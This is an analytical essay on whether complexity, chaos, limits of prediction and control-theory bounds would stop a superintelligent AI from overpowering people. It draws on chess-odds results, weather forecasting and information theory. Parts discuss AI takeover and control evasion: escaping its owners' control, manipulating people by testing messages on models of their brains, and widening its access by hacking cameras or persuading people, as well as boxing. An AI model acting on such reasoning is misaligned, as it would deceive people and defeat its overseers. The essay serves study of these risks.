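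In *Complexity no bar to AI*, a forum discussion of Gwern's essay, one commenter replied that complexity is still a decent guide to difficulty. For example, sorting a list is easy in theory and in practice, while simulating quantum mechanics is hard in both. The commenter recommended asking how hard it is to find an approximate answer in the average case, rather than an exact answer in the worst case. This is a sensible amendment, and it means a critic has to show that the tasks involved in gaining power are hard on average, even to approximate, which a proof of NP-hardness does not establish.

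Gwern next replies that two agents can face the same growth in difficulty and still perform very differently, because one has better programs or more hardware. How much this matters depends on how fast the difficulty grows. If the work grows with the square of the problem's size, a thousand times more computing power allows a problem about 32 times larger, and if it grows with the cube, 10 times larger. But if each added element doubles the work, the same increase allows only 10 more elements. For problems of this last kind, Gwern's reply about hardware is weak, and the argument depends mainly on the replies about typical cases and approximation.

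Gwern points out that a small advantage can bring a large reward, as when a horse wins a race by a fraction of a second. Chess ratings show how an advantage in single games builds up over a match. In 2016 the best program, Komodo, had a rating 476 points above Carlsen's peak, which implies that it would score about 94 percent against him in single games. If that score is treated as its chance of winning each game, Komodo would win 99.8 percent of five-game matches. Another of Gwern's examples is less convincing. An investor who starts level with a rival and earns 1 percent a year more will be only about 60 percent richer after fifty years. That advantage might well be worth a fortune, but everyone else would have decades to respond.

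Naam's own argument is about AI systems that design better AI systems. He supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. If a team with an intelligence of 1 builds an AI with an intelligence of 2, that AI could then design a successor with an intelligence of only about 1.4, the square root of 2, which is 70 percent of its own. Gwern objects that the AI could get 100 percent just by copying itself. The calculation is also inconsistent, because by the same rule the team could only have built a machine with an intelligence of 1. If the rule is adjusted so that the team can build a machine with an intelligence of 2, that machine can build one of 2.8, followed by 3.4 and 3.7, and the series levels off at 4. Diminishing returns prevent a runaway in this model, but the machines still end up four times as intelligent as the whole team that built the first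 one.

Gwern also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observed that the limits of complexity theory plausibly apply to human brains as much as to computers. To defeat humanity, robots would only need better rules of thumb than the ones evolution gave people, not perfect solutions to hard problems. This is the most important point in the exchange, because limits that apply equally to both sides would not protect humans from robots with better rules of thumb.

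### Design without exhaustive search

A reader of *10 quick takes about AGI* asked whether combinatorial explosion might still limit intelligence, since all problem-solving, like evolution, comes down to trying things until something works. Another reader replied that human engineers designed combustion engines and computer processors, which evolution never produced in billions of years of trial and error. Someone asked in advance whether a modern processor could be made without a hopeless amount of trial and error might well have guessed that it couldn't.

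Engineers avoid the combinatorial explosion largely by dividing a design into parts. Suppose a design involves 20 choices with 10 options each. If every choice affects every other, there are 10^20 designs to compare. If the choices fall into four groups of five that don't affect each other, an engineer can settle each group separately, which leaves only 400,000 combinations. Theory rules out many more, because someone who understands heat and pressure can tell that an engine would melt without building it.

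The participant who replied claimed only that engineering gives weak evidence about technologies nobody has built. That seems right, since people know of the engines that worked, and intractable designs left no products behind. Another participant objected that the popular claim is that a superintelligence would get a radical new technology right on the first try. The answer was that it wouldn't have to, so long as it needed far fewer experiments than people would. Allowing for some experiments makes the technology more plausible, but it also gives people more chances to notice, since experiments take time, materials and equipment.

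A more basic difference between engineering and conflict is that an opponent can deliberately make a problem as hard as possible, so the worst case matters in practice. Gwern mentions a small example from programming. The sorting method Quicksort is usually very fast, but an attacker who knows how it works may be able to feed it lists that make it extremely slow.

Cryptography depends on people being able to choose hard problems. A 128-bit encryption key is one of 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible keys. A computer that tested a billion billion keys per second would need about 10 trillion years to try them all. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost nothing to the defender's. If a cipher has no shortcut, an attacker can only guess, and greater intelligence doesn't improve the guesses. A large quantum computer would help the attacker, but with a cipher of this kind the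 defender could compensate by doubling the length of the key.

Nobody has proved that the ciphers in everyday use are secure, and a superintelligence might find shortcuts that people have missed. It might also get at encrypted information without breaking the cipher. Gwern lists ways the US National Security Agency has done this, drawing on documents leaked by Edward Snowden. The agency has intercepted computers in the post and added hardware to them, tapped the private cables between data centres, and stolen encryption keys. A strong cipher doesn't prevent these attacks, so defending against them depends on people and ordinary software.

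### Chess with missing pieces

Leela Chess Zero is a free chess program that combines a neural network with search. Its recent games against people give unusually clear evidence of how far better play can make up for fewer resources, because Leela plays them "at odds", starting without one or more of its pieces. In the table, "3 min + 2 s" means the human player gets three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds for each move, and a draw counts as half a point.

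| Leela's handicap | Human opponent | Human's time | Score (Leela–human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight (early version) | David Navara, March 2024 | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 3–7 |
| Knight | Awonder Liang, December 2024 | Various fast games | 9.5–4.5 |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | 60 min + 30 s | 3.5–4.5 |
| Knight | Fabiano Caruana, January 2025 | 3 min + 2 s | 8.5–0.5 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura, mid-2025 | 3 min + 2 s | 9.5–4.5 |
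| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, 2025 | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 44.5–14.5 |
| Rook | Club players to international masters, November 2025 | 90 min + 30 s | 22–9 |
| Queen, for the opponent's knight | Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | 3 min + 1 s | 14–20 |

The first two results come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds programs on his home computers, posted the next two in a forum discussion with Blass, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). He posted Nakamura's result in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025). Kaufman has an obvious interest in the programs' success, but anyone can look up many of the games online.

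Caruana was second in the official world rankings when he lost so heavily with an extra knight. The last row gives the only victory in a prize challenge in which Leela gave up its queen and the opponent gave up a knight. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), titled players played more than 400 games with this amount of time, and only Xiong won more than he lost. Xiong had a losing record on his first day.

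People hold on to a material advantage much better when they have time to think. Benjamin, whose rating was well below Caruana's, narrowly won his match with an hour per game, while Leela spent only a second or two on each move. Kaufman estimates in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) that in long games Leela would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2,600 (a strong grandmaster) if it gives up a knight, and about 2,400 (an international master) if it gives up a rook. Even with more time, people still have to play extremely well. In the Jerusalem games at rook odds, nobody won with an accuracy below 97 percent, measured by how closely the moves matched a strong program's choices, and some players lost with 90 to 92 percent.

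Leela became so good at this through specialized training rather than more search. Between the matches against Navara and Liang, who had almost the same rating, its developers replaced the ordinary neural network with a specialized one. Marcogio9 (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, explains that they trained the new network on games at knight odds against a program that imitated strong human play. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler observed that at odds, creating and maintaining tension matters much more than playing the best moves, even if that means giving up more pawns. Kaufman adds that the side with less material should avoid equal exchanges of pieces, since being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4.

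Extra computation can make a player worse at beating an opponent if it relies on wrong assumptions about that opponent. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that, with Leela's earlier search method, examining more positions improved its play at odds only up to about 800 positions per move without a queen, 10,000 without a rook and 20,000 without a knight. Beyond that, Leela began to play like the best ordinary programs, which are worse at odds. The likely reason is that deep search assumes an opponent who replies perfectly. A player without a rook is lost against such an opponent anyway, so the search gives little reason to choose a position in which a human would go wrong. A new search method gained Leela about 150 rating points against people.

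These results support the conversion premise more firmly than an analogy with lions does, but only for moderate disadvantages. The usual count values a pawn at 1, a knight or bishop at 3, a rook at 5 and a queen at 9, so each side starts with 39 points. Leela has 92 percent of its opponent's material when it starts without a knight, 87 percent without a rook and 77 percent without a queen. These values are rough, and Kaufman thinks they fit the opening position badly. Still, a program that started with almost no property or authority would face a far greater disadvantage against a whole civilization. Unlike a chess player, it could also win over people on the other side, as Cortés did in Mexico.

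Chess favours the better player in other ways. Its rules are fixed and both players can see the whole board, so a program can work out what position any sequence of moves will produce. It can also practise and lose without consequences, and by December 2025 Leela's odds programs had played more than a million games against opponents online. The human player has to take turns and can't ask another program for help, change the rules or switch Leela off. Opponents in politics or war have none of these limits, and much of the situation is hidden. A planner there has to predict what each action will lead to before it can usefully search through sequences of actions, and those predictions may be wrong from the first step.

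## Chaos and the limits of prediction

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in the universe. If it could also analyse this information, he wrote, it would see the future as plainly as the past. Such an intelligence could search through long plans and always know where each step would lead. Real planners measure the world imperfectly, and in some systems a tiny measurement error soon grows into a large prediction error.

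Chaos is the exponential growth of small differences in starting conditions in a system that follows fixed laws. Two copies of a chaotic system that start out almost the same will end up behaving quite differently, even if nothing random happens to either. Mathematicians call this sensitive dependence on initial conditions.

### How quickly errors grow

Suppose a forecaster's first measurement is wrong by a small amount δ₀. In a chaotic system, the error after a time t is about

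δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt)

until it becomes large. The number λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which errors grow, and in a chaotic system it is greater than zero. If the forecaster can tolerate an error of Δ, the forecast remains useful until δ₀ e^(λT) = Δ. Taking logarithms gives

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

If Δ is the error of a simple baseline, such as always guessing the average, then T is the prediction horizon, the time after which a forecast is no better than that baseline. Making the first measurement k times more accurate adds (ln k)/λ to the horizon, however long it already was. Accuracy therefore has to improve exponentially for the horizon to lengthen steadily, much as a chess program has to search exponentially more positions to look steadily further ahead.

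In *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, Guinn illustrates this with a rule that turns each number into the next:

x(t) = x(t−1)² − 1.9

Starting from 0.5, the rule gives −1.65, then about 0.82, −1.22 and −0.40. Squaring turns a small error δ in x into an error of about 2xδ, so each step multiplies the error by twice the size of x. The multiplier is 3.3 when x is −1.65 and 0.8 when x is −0.40, so errors shrink in some steps, but on average they grow.

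Guinn treated x as a position in metres, with one step per second, and moved the starting point by 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom. The two sequences stayed close for about 44 steps and then diverged completely. Guinn also counted the steps until a prediction was wrong by more than 50 percent. This horizon was 49 steps with an atom-sized error and 74 steps with an error a million times smaller. The extra 25 steps imply a λ of ln(1,000,000)/25, or about 0.55 per step, so errors grow by an average of 74 percent at each step. Even with an error as small as the Planck length (1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres), which Guinn takes to be the smallest measurable distance, the horizon would be only 3.14 times as long as with the atom-sized error.

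How far ahead a chaotic system can be predicted depends largely on λ, the rate at which small errors grow. The churning of rock in the Earth's mantle may be chaotic, but too slowly to interfere with anyone's plans. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) estimates that errors in predicting it would take at least 100,000 years to grow appreciably.

### A ball between three disks

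Heninger (2023) works through a physical example in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, written for AI Impacts. Three round disks of radius R stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, with a gap L between each pair. A ball bounces among them without losing speed, and the player wants to keep it between the disks as long as possible.

If the ball's line of travel misses the centre of a disk by a distance b, the ball strikes the disk at an angle θ from head-on, where b = R sin θ. A second ball on a parallel path a tiny distance db to one side strikes at an angle that differs by dθ = db/(R cos θ). The two balls then leave in directions that differ by 2dθ, and after crossing the gap they are at least 2L dθ apart. Because cos θ is never more than 1, each bounce multiplies the distance between them by at least 2L/R.

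With disks of radius 2 cm and gaps of 5 cm, the multiplier is 5. After 12 bounces, an error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres grows by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. This is more than a disk's radius, so if one ball hit a disk in the centre, the other would miss it. A player who could place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre could predict its path for about three bounces. Placing it a million times more precisely would extend this only about fourfold, to around 12 bounces.

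Heninger concludes that nobody, however intelligent, could predict the ball's path for more than 12 bounces. He argues that its position can't be measured more precisely than the width of an atom, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle would make its speed less certain. But a pinball is so heavy that the principle would allow an 80-gram ball to be located to within roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times more precisely than Heninger assumes. That extra precision would add only ten bounces, and the vibrating atoms on the surfaces of the disks would probably spoil the forecast sooner. The limit of 12 bounces is therefore approximate, but the true limit is not far above it, and more thought would not remove it.

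### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

The pinball formula sets no final limit on foresight, since every fivefold improvement in measurement makes one more bounce predictable, until physical limits prevent better measurement. Weather may be harder to predict, because errors about small features, such as a single cloud, grow faster than errors about a storm system and then spread to the larger scale. Each improvement in measurement therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first halving of the error added two days to a forecast, the second added one day, the third added half a day, and so on, all the halvings together could never add more than four days. Meteorologists call this the "real" butterfly effect, to distinguish it from ordinary chaos.

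*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the usual limit of about two weeks on weather forecasts to a 1966 report in which errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Later estimates are slightly longer. One study found that cutting the initial error to a tenth of today's would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days, and simulations have suggested 17 days there and more than 20 in the tropics. An average of many forecasts retains some skill for up to about 23 days, because random errors partly cancel.

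AI models have changed how weather forecasters work. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models beat the best physics-based models on many common measures while using a tiny fraction of the computing power. They learn from about 40 years of records, although an earlier estimate was that around 10³⁰ years would be needed. So when someone estimates that a task is impossible, the estimate may only reflect the methods they had in mind.

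Vonich and Hakim claimed evidence against the two-week limit. They took GraphCast, an AI weather model, and adjusted its starting conditions to make its forecasts match the weather that had followed. For 732 starting times in 2020, this reduced the error at ten days by an average of 86 percent. In 61 cases, they adjusted the starting conditions to fit 32 days of weather, and GraphCast's forecasts kept useful skill for 27.5 days and detectable skill for 33.

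This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the method uses the weather it is supposed to predict. The 27.5 days of useful skill fall entirely within the 32 days of weather that Vonich and Hakim used to choose the starting conditions. When they used only 14 days, the advantage lasted until about day 30, 16 days after the last weather they had used. Some of the adjustments also compensated for GraphCast's own faults. At four days, the new starting conditions reduced GraphCast's error by 62 percent, but that of another AI model, Pangu-Weather, by only 21 percent. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that they have no way to find such starting conditions in real time.

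Results from AI weather models suggest that small errors may affect large weather systems less than meteorologists had thought, but these models are weak evidence on this point. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent ones and found that they do not reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors well. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the missing growth to training data that leave out small, fast processes. Pangu-Weather has separate networks for different time steps. The network that advances 24 hours at a time stayed skilful for 9.3 days, while the one that advances an hour at a time had much faster error growth and stayed skilful for only 2.0 days.

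The same pattern appeared in a simplified model of the atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network given only the slow variables, at longer intervals, forecast them about seven times better than a network given everything. In the first network, errors grew at about an eighth of the true rate. It had apparently learned how the fast variables affect the slow ones on average, without tracking them. Finding the right amount of detail to ignore is a cognitive skill that a calculation about measurement error leaves out.

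As of 2026, nobody has shown that AI can forecast the weather on particular days well beyond two weeks ahead. Scientists still dispute whether such forecasts are physically possible, so Guinn goes too far in treating a limit of 15 to 16 days as settled for all intelligent beings.

### A provable ceiling on some skills

Heninger's pinball calculation is part of a larger investigation into what chaos implies for AI. In the introduction to that investigation, *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) accept that many tasks undoubtedly leave plenty of room to improve on human performance. For certain other tasks, they conclude, "we can prove that there is a low ceiling". This ceiling would apply to every possible AI system, because they allow a superintelligence any amount of cognitive ability and computing power, so long as it obeys the laws of physics.

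This refutes the idea that a sufficiently intelligent system could outperform people by a wide margin at everything. It also counts against a kind of story that Heninger and Johnson say circulates among people worried about AI. In this kind of story, an AI system confined to a computer says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation. That starts a chain of events that ends with factories building weapons, and the system foresaw every step. No intelligence could foresee such a chain, because somewhere in it a chaotic process would magnify an error that nobody could have measured. Heninger and Johnson add that few people's worries depend on this story.

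The headroom premise is narrower than the idea Heninger and Johnson refute, since it concerns only the tasks that decide conflicts. They give reasons why chaos may matter less for those tasks than their argument first suggests. Most things people care about involve many interacting variables, which makes chaos hard to prove. No one has a proof for a war or an election like the one for three disks and a ball. Even when a system is chaotic, someone may be able to redesign it to remove the chaos, or steer it towards one pattern of behaviour.

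Barak and Edelman argued that unpredictability would help people with narrow AI tools compete with a superintelligence, because skill at detailed prediction counts for less in long-term plans. Heninger and Johnson think this unlikely, since people are bad at many things that do not look inherently unpredictable. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that an AI system could be far more capable than present humanity without being omniscient. The commenter's example is a system that might one day do the work of ten trillion unusually intelligent and conscientious people, each thinking a hundred times faster than normal.

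### Predicting a brain

Heninger and Johnson argue that parts of the brain are chaotic, and that even the best physically possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second in anything that depends on those parts. If so, an AI system could not learn exactly what someone will do by running a copy of that person's brain.

The evidence of chaos reviewed in AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) is strongest at small scales. Single neurons of several animals can fire chaotically. In connected neurons from guinea pigs, errors double every 5 to 10 milliseconds. When a light flashes fewer than 9 times a second, the retina responds to each flash in the same way. As the frequency rises, its response repeats only every second flash, then every fourth, and becomes chaotic above 15 flashes a second. In a rabbit's brain, the neurons that process smells fire chaotically until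 the rabbit detects a smell it has learned, then settle into a regular rhythm.

The evidence for chaos in the whole brain is mixed. Scalp recordings show clear chaos during epileptic seizures, when errors double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. At that rate, a measurement a thousand times better would extend a forecast by only three to five seconds. But researchers disagree about whether normal recordings show chaos or just noise, and one whom the Japanese institute RIKEN (2024) interviewed said that chaos in the brain is still debated. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that some important aspects of human behaviour are inherently unpredictable, but they have not shown that errors grow all the way from atoms to actions. They call the strongest version of the claim, that people's long-term behaviour is wholly unpredictable, clearly false.

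The weak point in the argument is the step from unpredictable neurons to unpredictable behaviour. Nobody can say which of a colleague's neurons will fire at nine o'clock next Monday, but it may be easy to predict that she will be at her desk. Wang's *A week in the life of the human brain* describes recordings from inside the brains of twenty people over 3 to 12 days of ordinary life. Their brain networks settled into stable states that predicted what they were doing, with bursts of chaotic activity when they switched tasks. This would fit a brain that is predictable most of the time but hard to predict when someone is changing what they do, which may be when a manipulator most wants to know what will happen.

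A manipulator may not need to know exactly what someone will do. Weather forecasters run a model many times from slightly different starting points to estimate the chance of rain. If an AI system had a good enough model of a person, it could similarly test each wording of a message on the model a thousand times and choose the one that worked most often. Heninger and Johnson accept that such statistical predictions may be possible, but warn that the probabilities could change chaotically. They also suspect that human intuition about other people, which uses one brain to imitate another, may be hard to improve on, though chaos theory does not settle whether it is.

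### Planning in a chaotic world

Chaotic systems often have averages and bounds that are easy to predict. The numbers in Guinn's example always stay between −2 and 2. A casino cannot predict the next spin of a roulette wheel, but if gamblers place a million one-euro bets on red at a wheel with 37 numbers, the casino can expect to make about 27,000 euros, and will almost certainly make between 24,000 and 30,000.

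This kind of prediction may not favour the more intelligent side, though. Guinn points out that a crude measurement gives the range of x almost as well as a precise one, so people can know the bounds too. Heninger and Johnson allow that a superintelligence might find statistical patterns that people have missed. But some chaotic systems switch between patterns, which makes even their averages unpredictable. Averages are also little help to a planner who needs a particular result on a single occasion, such as red on one spin of a roulette wheel.

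A planner can sometimes avoid the chaos. Heninger notes that professional pinball players catch the ball with a flipper and shoot it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. They rarely let it bounce freely. Critics in the discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* cited this against Heninger's claim that without prediction there can be no strategy for performing consistently well. His calculation limits how long anyone can predict a freely bouncing ball, but places no comparable limit on the score. One critic added that a player who really needed a high score could tamper with the machine. Another commenter wrote that an AI system that only answers questions would suggest plans "that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things".

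This reply shows that plans can work even when events are unpredictable. It does not show that such a plan exists for every goal, or that a particular AI system could carry it out. Tampering with a pinball machine requires access to the machine, and traffic engineers can design roads that keep traffic flowing smoothly because a government lets them build roads. A planner can keep a chaotic process on course by constantly watching and correcting it, but only while in contact with it. Opponents can also add unpredictability deliberately. If guards roll dice to decide when to inspect, greater intelligence won't reveal when the next inspection is due, and an intruder has to find a plan that works no matter when the guards arrive.

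The limits of prediction, like those of complexity theory, apply to people as well as AI systems. People still build cities, win wars and cure diseases, so chaos does not make effective planning impossible. To argue that chaos protects people from a superintelligence, a critic would have to show that people already exploit nearly all the predictability there is, which is hard to believe while scientists keep finding more.

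A better forecaster has an advantage only in events that it can predict and its rival can't. Suppose a person can predict the pinball for three bounces and a machine for twelve. If they bet on where the ball will be after six bounces, the machine wins every time, but after twenty, both are guessing. The value of the machine's advantage depends on how much is decided by events within that range. Guinn concedes that a machine able to predict the stock market five seconds further ahead than its competitors could dominate trading, where five seconds is enough to buy and sell. In a struggle that lasts for years, both sides will face many events that neither can predict. Surviving these depends partly on reserves of people, money and territory, and an AI system that starts with almost none of them may not survive the first serious setback it fails to predict.

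## Control through feedback and noisy channels

A thermostat can keep a house at 20 degrees all winter without forecasting anything. It measures the temperature and turns the heating on when the house is too cold and off when it is warm enough. It works equally well whether the cold came from the weather or an open window. This is feedback, which means observing the result of an action and using it to correct the next one. An AI system that could steer events this way would need to foresee much less, so the limits on prediction may not limit its power as much.

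### Correction instead of prediction

Feedback can hold a system steady even when nobody could forecast what it would do by itself. Suppose an object's distance from a target grows fivefold at every step, as errors do in the pinball calculation. To predict its position 20 steps ahead to within a centimetre, a forecaster would have to measure its starting position to within 10⁻¹⁶ metres, less than the width of a proton.

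A controller that can push the object needs only a ruler accurate to a millimetre. At each step it measures the object's distance from the target and pushes the object back by that distance. This leaves an error of at most 1 mm, which grows to at most 5 mm before the next correction. If nothing else disturbs the object, it stays within 5 mm of the target for as long as the controller keeps working. Anyone who knows about the controller can also predict roughly where the object will be in a year.

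Fast correction helps because errors have little time to grow. Experimental fusion reactors depend on control systems that adjust magnetic fields thousands of times a second to keep an unstable plasma in position. But fast correction doesn't work without enough force, which is why meteorologists can't steer a hurricane away from land even though they watch it continuously.

### What long-range forecasts are worth

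People who can correct their course as they go may not need to see far ahead. In *Prediction*, the economists Millner and Heyen (2021) found that for someone who can adjust, short-range accuracy can be much more important than long-range accuracy, even when the distant future is very uncertain and adjusting is expensive.

Millner and Heyen's 2018 draft sets out the model. In each period a decision-maker chooses a number X, such as a firm's output. The best choice, θ, depends on outside conditions that keep changing. Her loss in each period is

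½(X − θ)² + ½α(change in X)²,

where α measures how expensive it is to adjust. She also receives new forecasts for all future periods, so she learns more about each period as it approaches. Because the cost of a change rises with its square, ten small changes cost less than one large change. An early warning is therefore worth something, since it lets her start moving gradually.

If adjusting is free, she can ignore the long-range forecasts and respond to each period when it comes. Otherwise, her best choice is a weighted average of her current position and the values of θ she expects now and in future, with less weight on more distant periods. If α is 3, which Millner and Heyen consider fairly large, and she values each period 5 percent less than the one before, the weight falls by about 45 percent with each period. Her forecast for five periods ahead then gets about 5 percent as much weight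 as her estimate for the current period.

Long-range forecasts remain valuable for decisions that nobody can revise, such as what a farmer plants in spring. An AI system's decision to try to escape its owners' control might be one of these.

One commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* cited this work as evidence that control over outcomes reduces the need for long-range forecasts. That is plausible, but the model shows something narrower, because its decision-maker adapts to conditions she cannot influence and faces no opponent who adapts to her. The result suggests that an AI system could pursue distant aims without accurate long-range forecasts. But if such forecasts are worth little, a system that makes better ones gains little over people who can also adjust.

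### How much a controller has to observe

Feedback works only if the controller can tell what has gone wrong and has a suitable response. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby expressed this as the law of requisite variety in his 1956 book *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. Suppose that burglars can attack a building in 12 ways and the guards have three possible responses. Suppose also that, for any given response, different attacks lead to different outcomes. At least one of the responses has to deal with four or more attacks, so there must be at least four possible outcomes. In general,

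log(outcomes) ≥ log(disturbances) − log(responses).

To guarantee a single outcome, the guards would need 12 responses and a way of knowing which attack was under way. Ashby concluded that a regulator's ability to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication.

Ashby's law depends heavily on the assumption that no response produces the same outcome against two attacks. A strong enough door might stop all 12, and the guards would then need only one response. The law limits what guards can do with a given set of responses, but it doesn't limit how good a new response could be. It is a general result about regulators, and applying it to a conflict between people and an AI system requires a further argument about which responses each side has.

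Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a related limit that allows for probabilities. They measure uncertainty by its entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the possible states and p is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. They compare open-loop control, in which the controller acts without observing the system, with closed-loop control, in which it observes the system first. If ΔH is the reduction in entropy, then

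ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I,

where I is the information that the controller's observation gives about the state. Each bit that the controller observes can remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what the best open-loop control could remove.

Their simplest example works like a coin that a controller can either leave alone or turn over. If the controller doesn't look, the coin remains equally likely to show heads or tails. If it looks, it gains one bit and can make sure the coin shows heads by turning over any tails. If it looks through a blurred camera that is wrong 11 percent of the time, it gains only about half a bit. The best it can do then is trust the camera, which leaves the coin showing tails 11 percent of the time, with about half a bit of uncertainty remaining. A more intelligent controller could not do better with a single look through the same camera.

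Some actions reduce uncertainty without any observation. A machine that pressed every coin into a mould heads-up wouldn't need a camera. A rigid pendulum can balance upside down if a motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough, and friction will bring it upright from a range of starting angles. The ΔH(open) term in the inequality covers such cases. But when every available action makes small errors grow, as in Touchette and Lloyd's example of a chaotic system, control is impossible without observation.

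Their bound applies to a single action, as *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) notes in its review of this work. A controller that acts repeatedly can gather new information each time. Entropy also doesn't measure how much the possibilities matter. One bit can determine whether a power station runs, and a 50-bit password can open an account that holds billions. Limiting what a system observes therefore doesn't limit how much damage it can do, especially since people have already built powerful machines that respond to short commands. In *Information theoretic boxing of superintelligences*, Mckernon and Shovelain apply the bound directly to AI and propose containing a system by keeping it from learning enough to escape.

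### The data-rate theorem

Before each measurement, the drifting object could be anywhere up to 5 mm to either side of the target. The ruler narrows this to within 1 mm of the measured position, a fifth of the original range. The measurement therefore provides log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, of information, as much as the answer to a question with five equally likely answers. The controller needs at least this much at each step to keep its uncertainty from growing.

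The data-rate theorem extends this reasoning to systems with several independent disturbances. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the factors by which the disturbances grow at each step, then stabilizing the system requires a rate of information R, in bits per step, such that

R > Σ log₂ |λᵢ|,

where the sum includes only factors greater than 1. A system with factors of 5, 2 and 0.5 needs more than 2.32 + 1 = 3.32 bits per step. The third disturbance halves at every step, so the controller can ignore it. Dubnov (2026), in *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction*, explains the condition as a balance. With a factor of 2, for example, uncertainty grows by one bit per step, so at least one bit has to reach the controller per step to offset it.

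The original theorem assumes that a sensor measures the system perfectly and that information is lost only on the way to the controller. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar limit for imperfect sensors. Better analysis can recover information that is hard to find in the measurements, but if they carry too little information about the growing disturbances, no method of analysis can keep the average squared error within bounds.

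These results concern linear systems, in which a disturbance twice as large has effects twice as large. The basic theorem assumes the controller knows the growth factors. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) shows that if the controller knows them only roughly, the rate it needs also depends on how uncertain they are. Nonlinear systems are harder still. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) points out that keeping such a system near one point and stabilizing it from anywhere are fundamentally different problems.

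An economy or a political system is not linear, and nobody knows its growth factors. Dubnov conjectures a version of the condition for groups of components that coordinate by exchanging messages. None of these works applies the data-rate theorem to an AI system trying to control a society. The theorem is only an analogy there. It suggests that a controller must keep learning about a changing situation, but not how fast it must learn.

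### A noisy channel

Real channels also make mistakes. Channel capacity is the greatest rate, in bits, at which information can pass reliably through a noisy connection. Consider a channel that sends a 0 or a 1 and flips it with probability p. Its capacity, in bits per use, is

C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Suppose a controller has to hold the drifting object through a channel that flips 11 percent of its signals. Each use of the channel carries about 0.5 bit, and holding the object takes more than 2.32 bits per step, so the controller needs at least five uses per step (2.32/0.5 is 4.64). With only four, it receives at most 2 bits, enough to divide its uncertainty by 4 while the drift multiplies it by 5. Whatever method the controller used, its uncertainty would grow by at least 25 percent per step, or about ninefold in ten steps.

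Five uses may still be too few, because capacity measures how much a channel can carry when delay doesn't matter. A sender can spread a long message over thousands of uses of the channel, and the receiver can correct nearly all the errors at the end. A controller can't wait that long, because the disturbance grows in the meantime. Sahai and Mitter therefore use a stricter measure, anytime capacity, in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*. It requires the chance of a remaining mistake about an old signal to fall fast enough as the receiver waits.

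In the same illustration, suppose that new disturbances keep arriving and the controller wants to limit the average squared distance from the target. Even if the channel only repeated one yes-or-no answer about the direction of a disturbance, five uses per step would make the chance of a mistake fall only about tenfold with each step. The squared distance that results from a mistake grows 25-fold over the same step, so the average would have no limit. The controller would need at least seven uses per step to avoid this, and possibly more, because the channel also has to carry other information. A controller that only wants to stay close to the target most of the time can manage with fewer uses.

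### What intelligence can add

In *Interface bound agents #3*, the blogger billjackson7 applies this reasoning to AI by combining channel capacity with the data processing inequality, the theorem that analyzing a sensor's readings cannot produce more information about the world than the readings already contain. For instance, a system that receives one audio sample per second might follow slow Morse code but could never make out speech.

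The post also gives the example of a robot that has to arrange ten objects on an 8 × 8 grid. Each position takes 6 bits to specify, so the whole arrangement takes 60 bits, or a minute at one bit per second. The post argues that if vibration moves the objects out of place within about ten seconds, the robot can never finish, no matter how intelligent it is.

This is right if every instruction has to pass through the narrow channel. But if the robot already has a program for arranging the objects in alphabetical order, one bit is enough to start it. Similarly, a general can move an army with a ten-word order because thousands of trained people use what they already know to work out the rest. Capacity limits how many different messages a system can send in a given time, but the effect of each message depends on who receives it and whether they obey.

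A more intelligent system can make better use of a given channel. In *Interface-bound agents #2*, billjackson7, who describes himself as new to control theory, gives the example of recovering sound from a video by analyzing tiny vibrations in the picture. He distinguishes this from adding sensors, such as cameras throughout a factory, or actuators, such as more robots. Better analysis can bring a system closer to the capacity of its channels, but only new or improved equipment can raise that capacity. He suggests that an intelligent system might use a narrow connection to obtain progressively wider ones, for example by hacking into existing cameras or persuading someone to install new ones.

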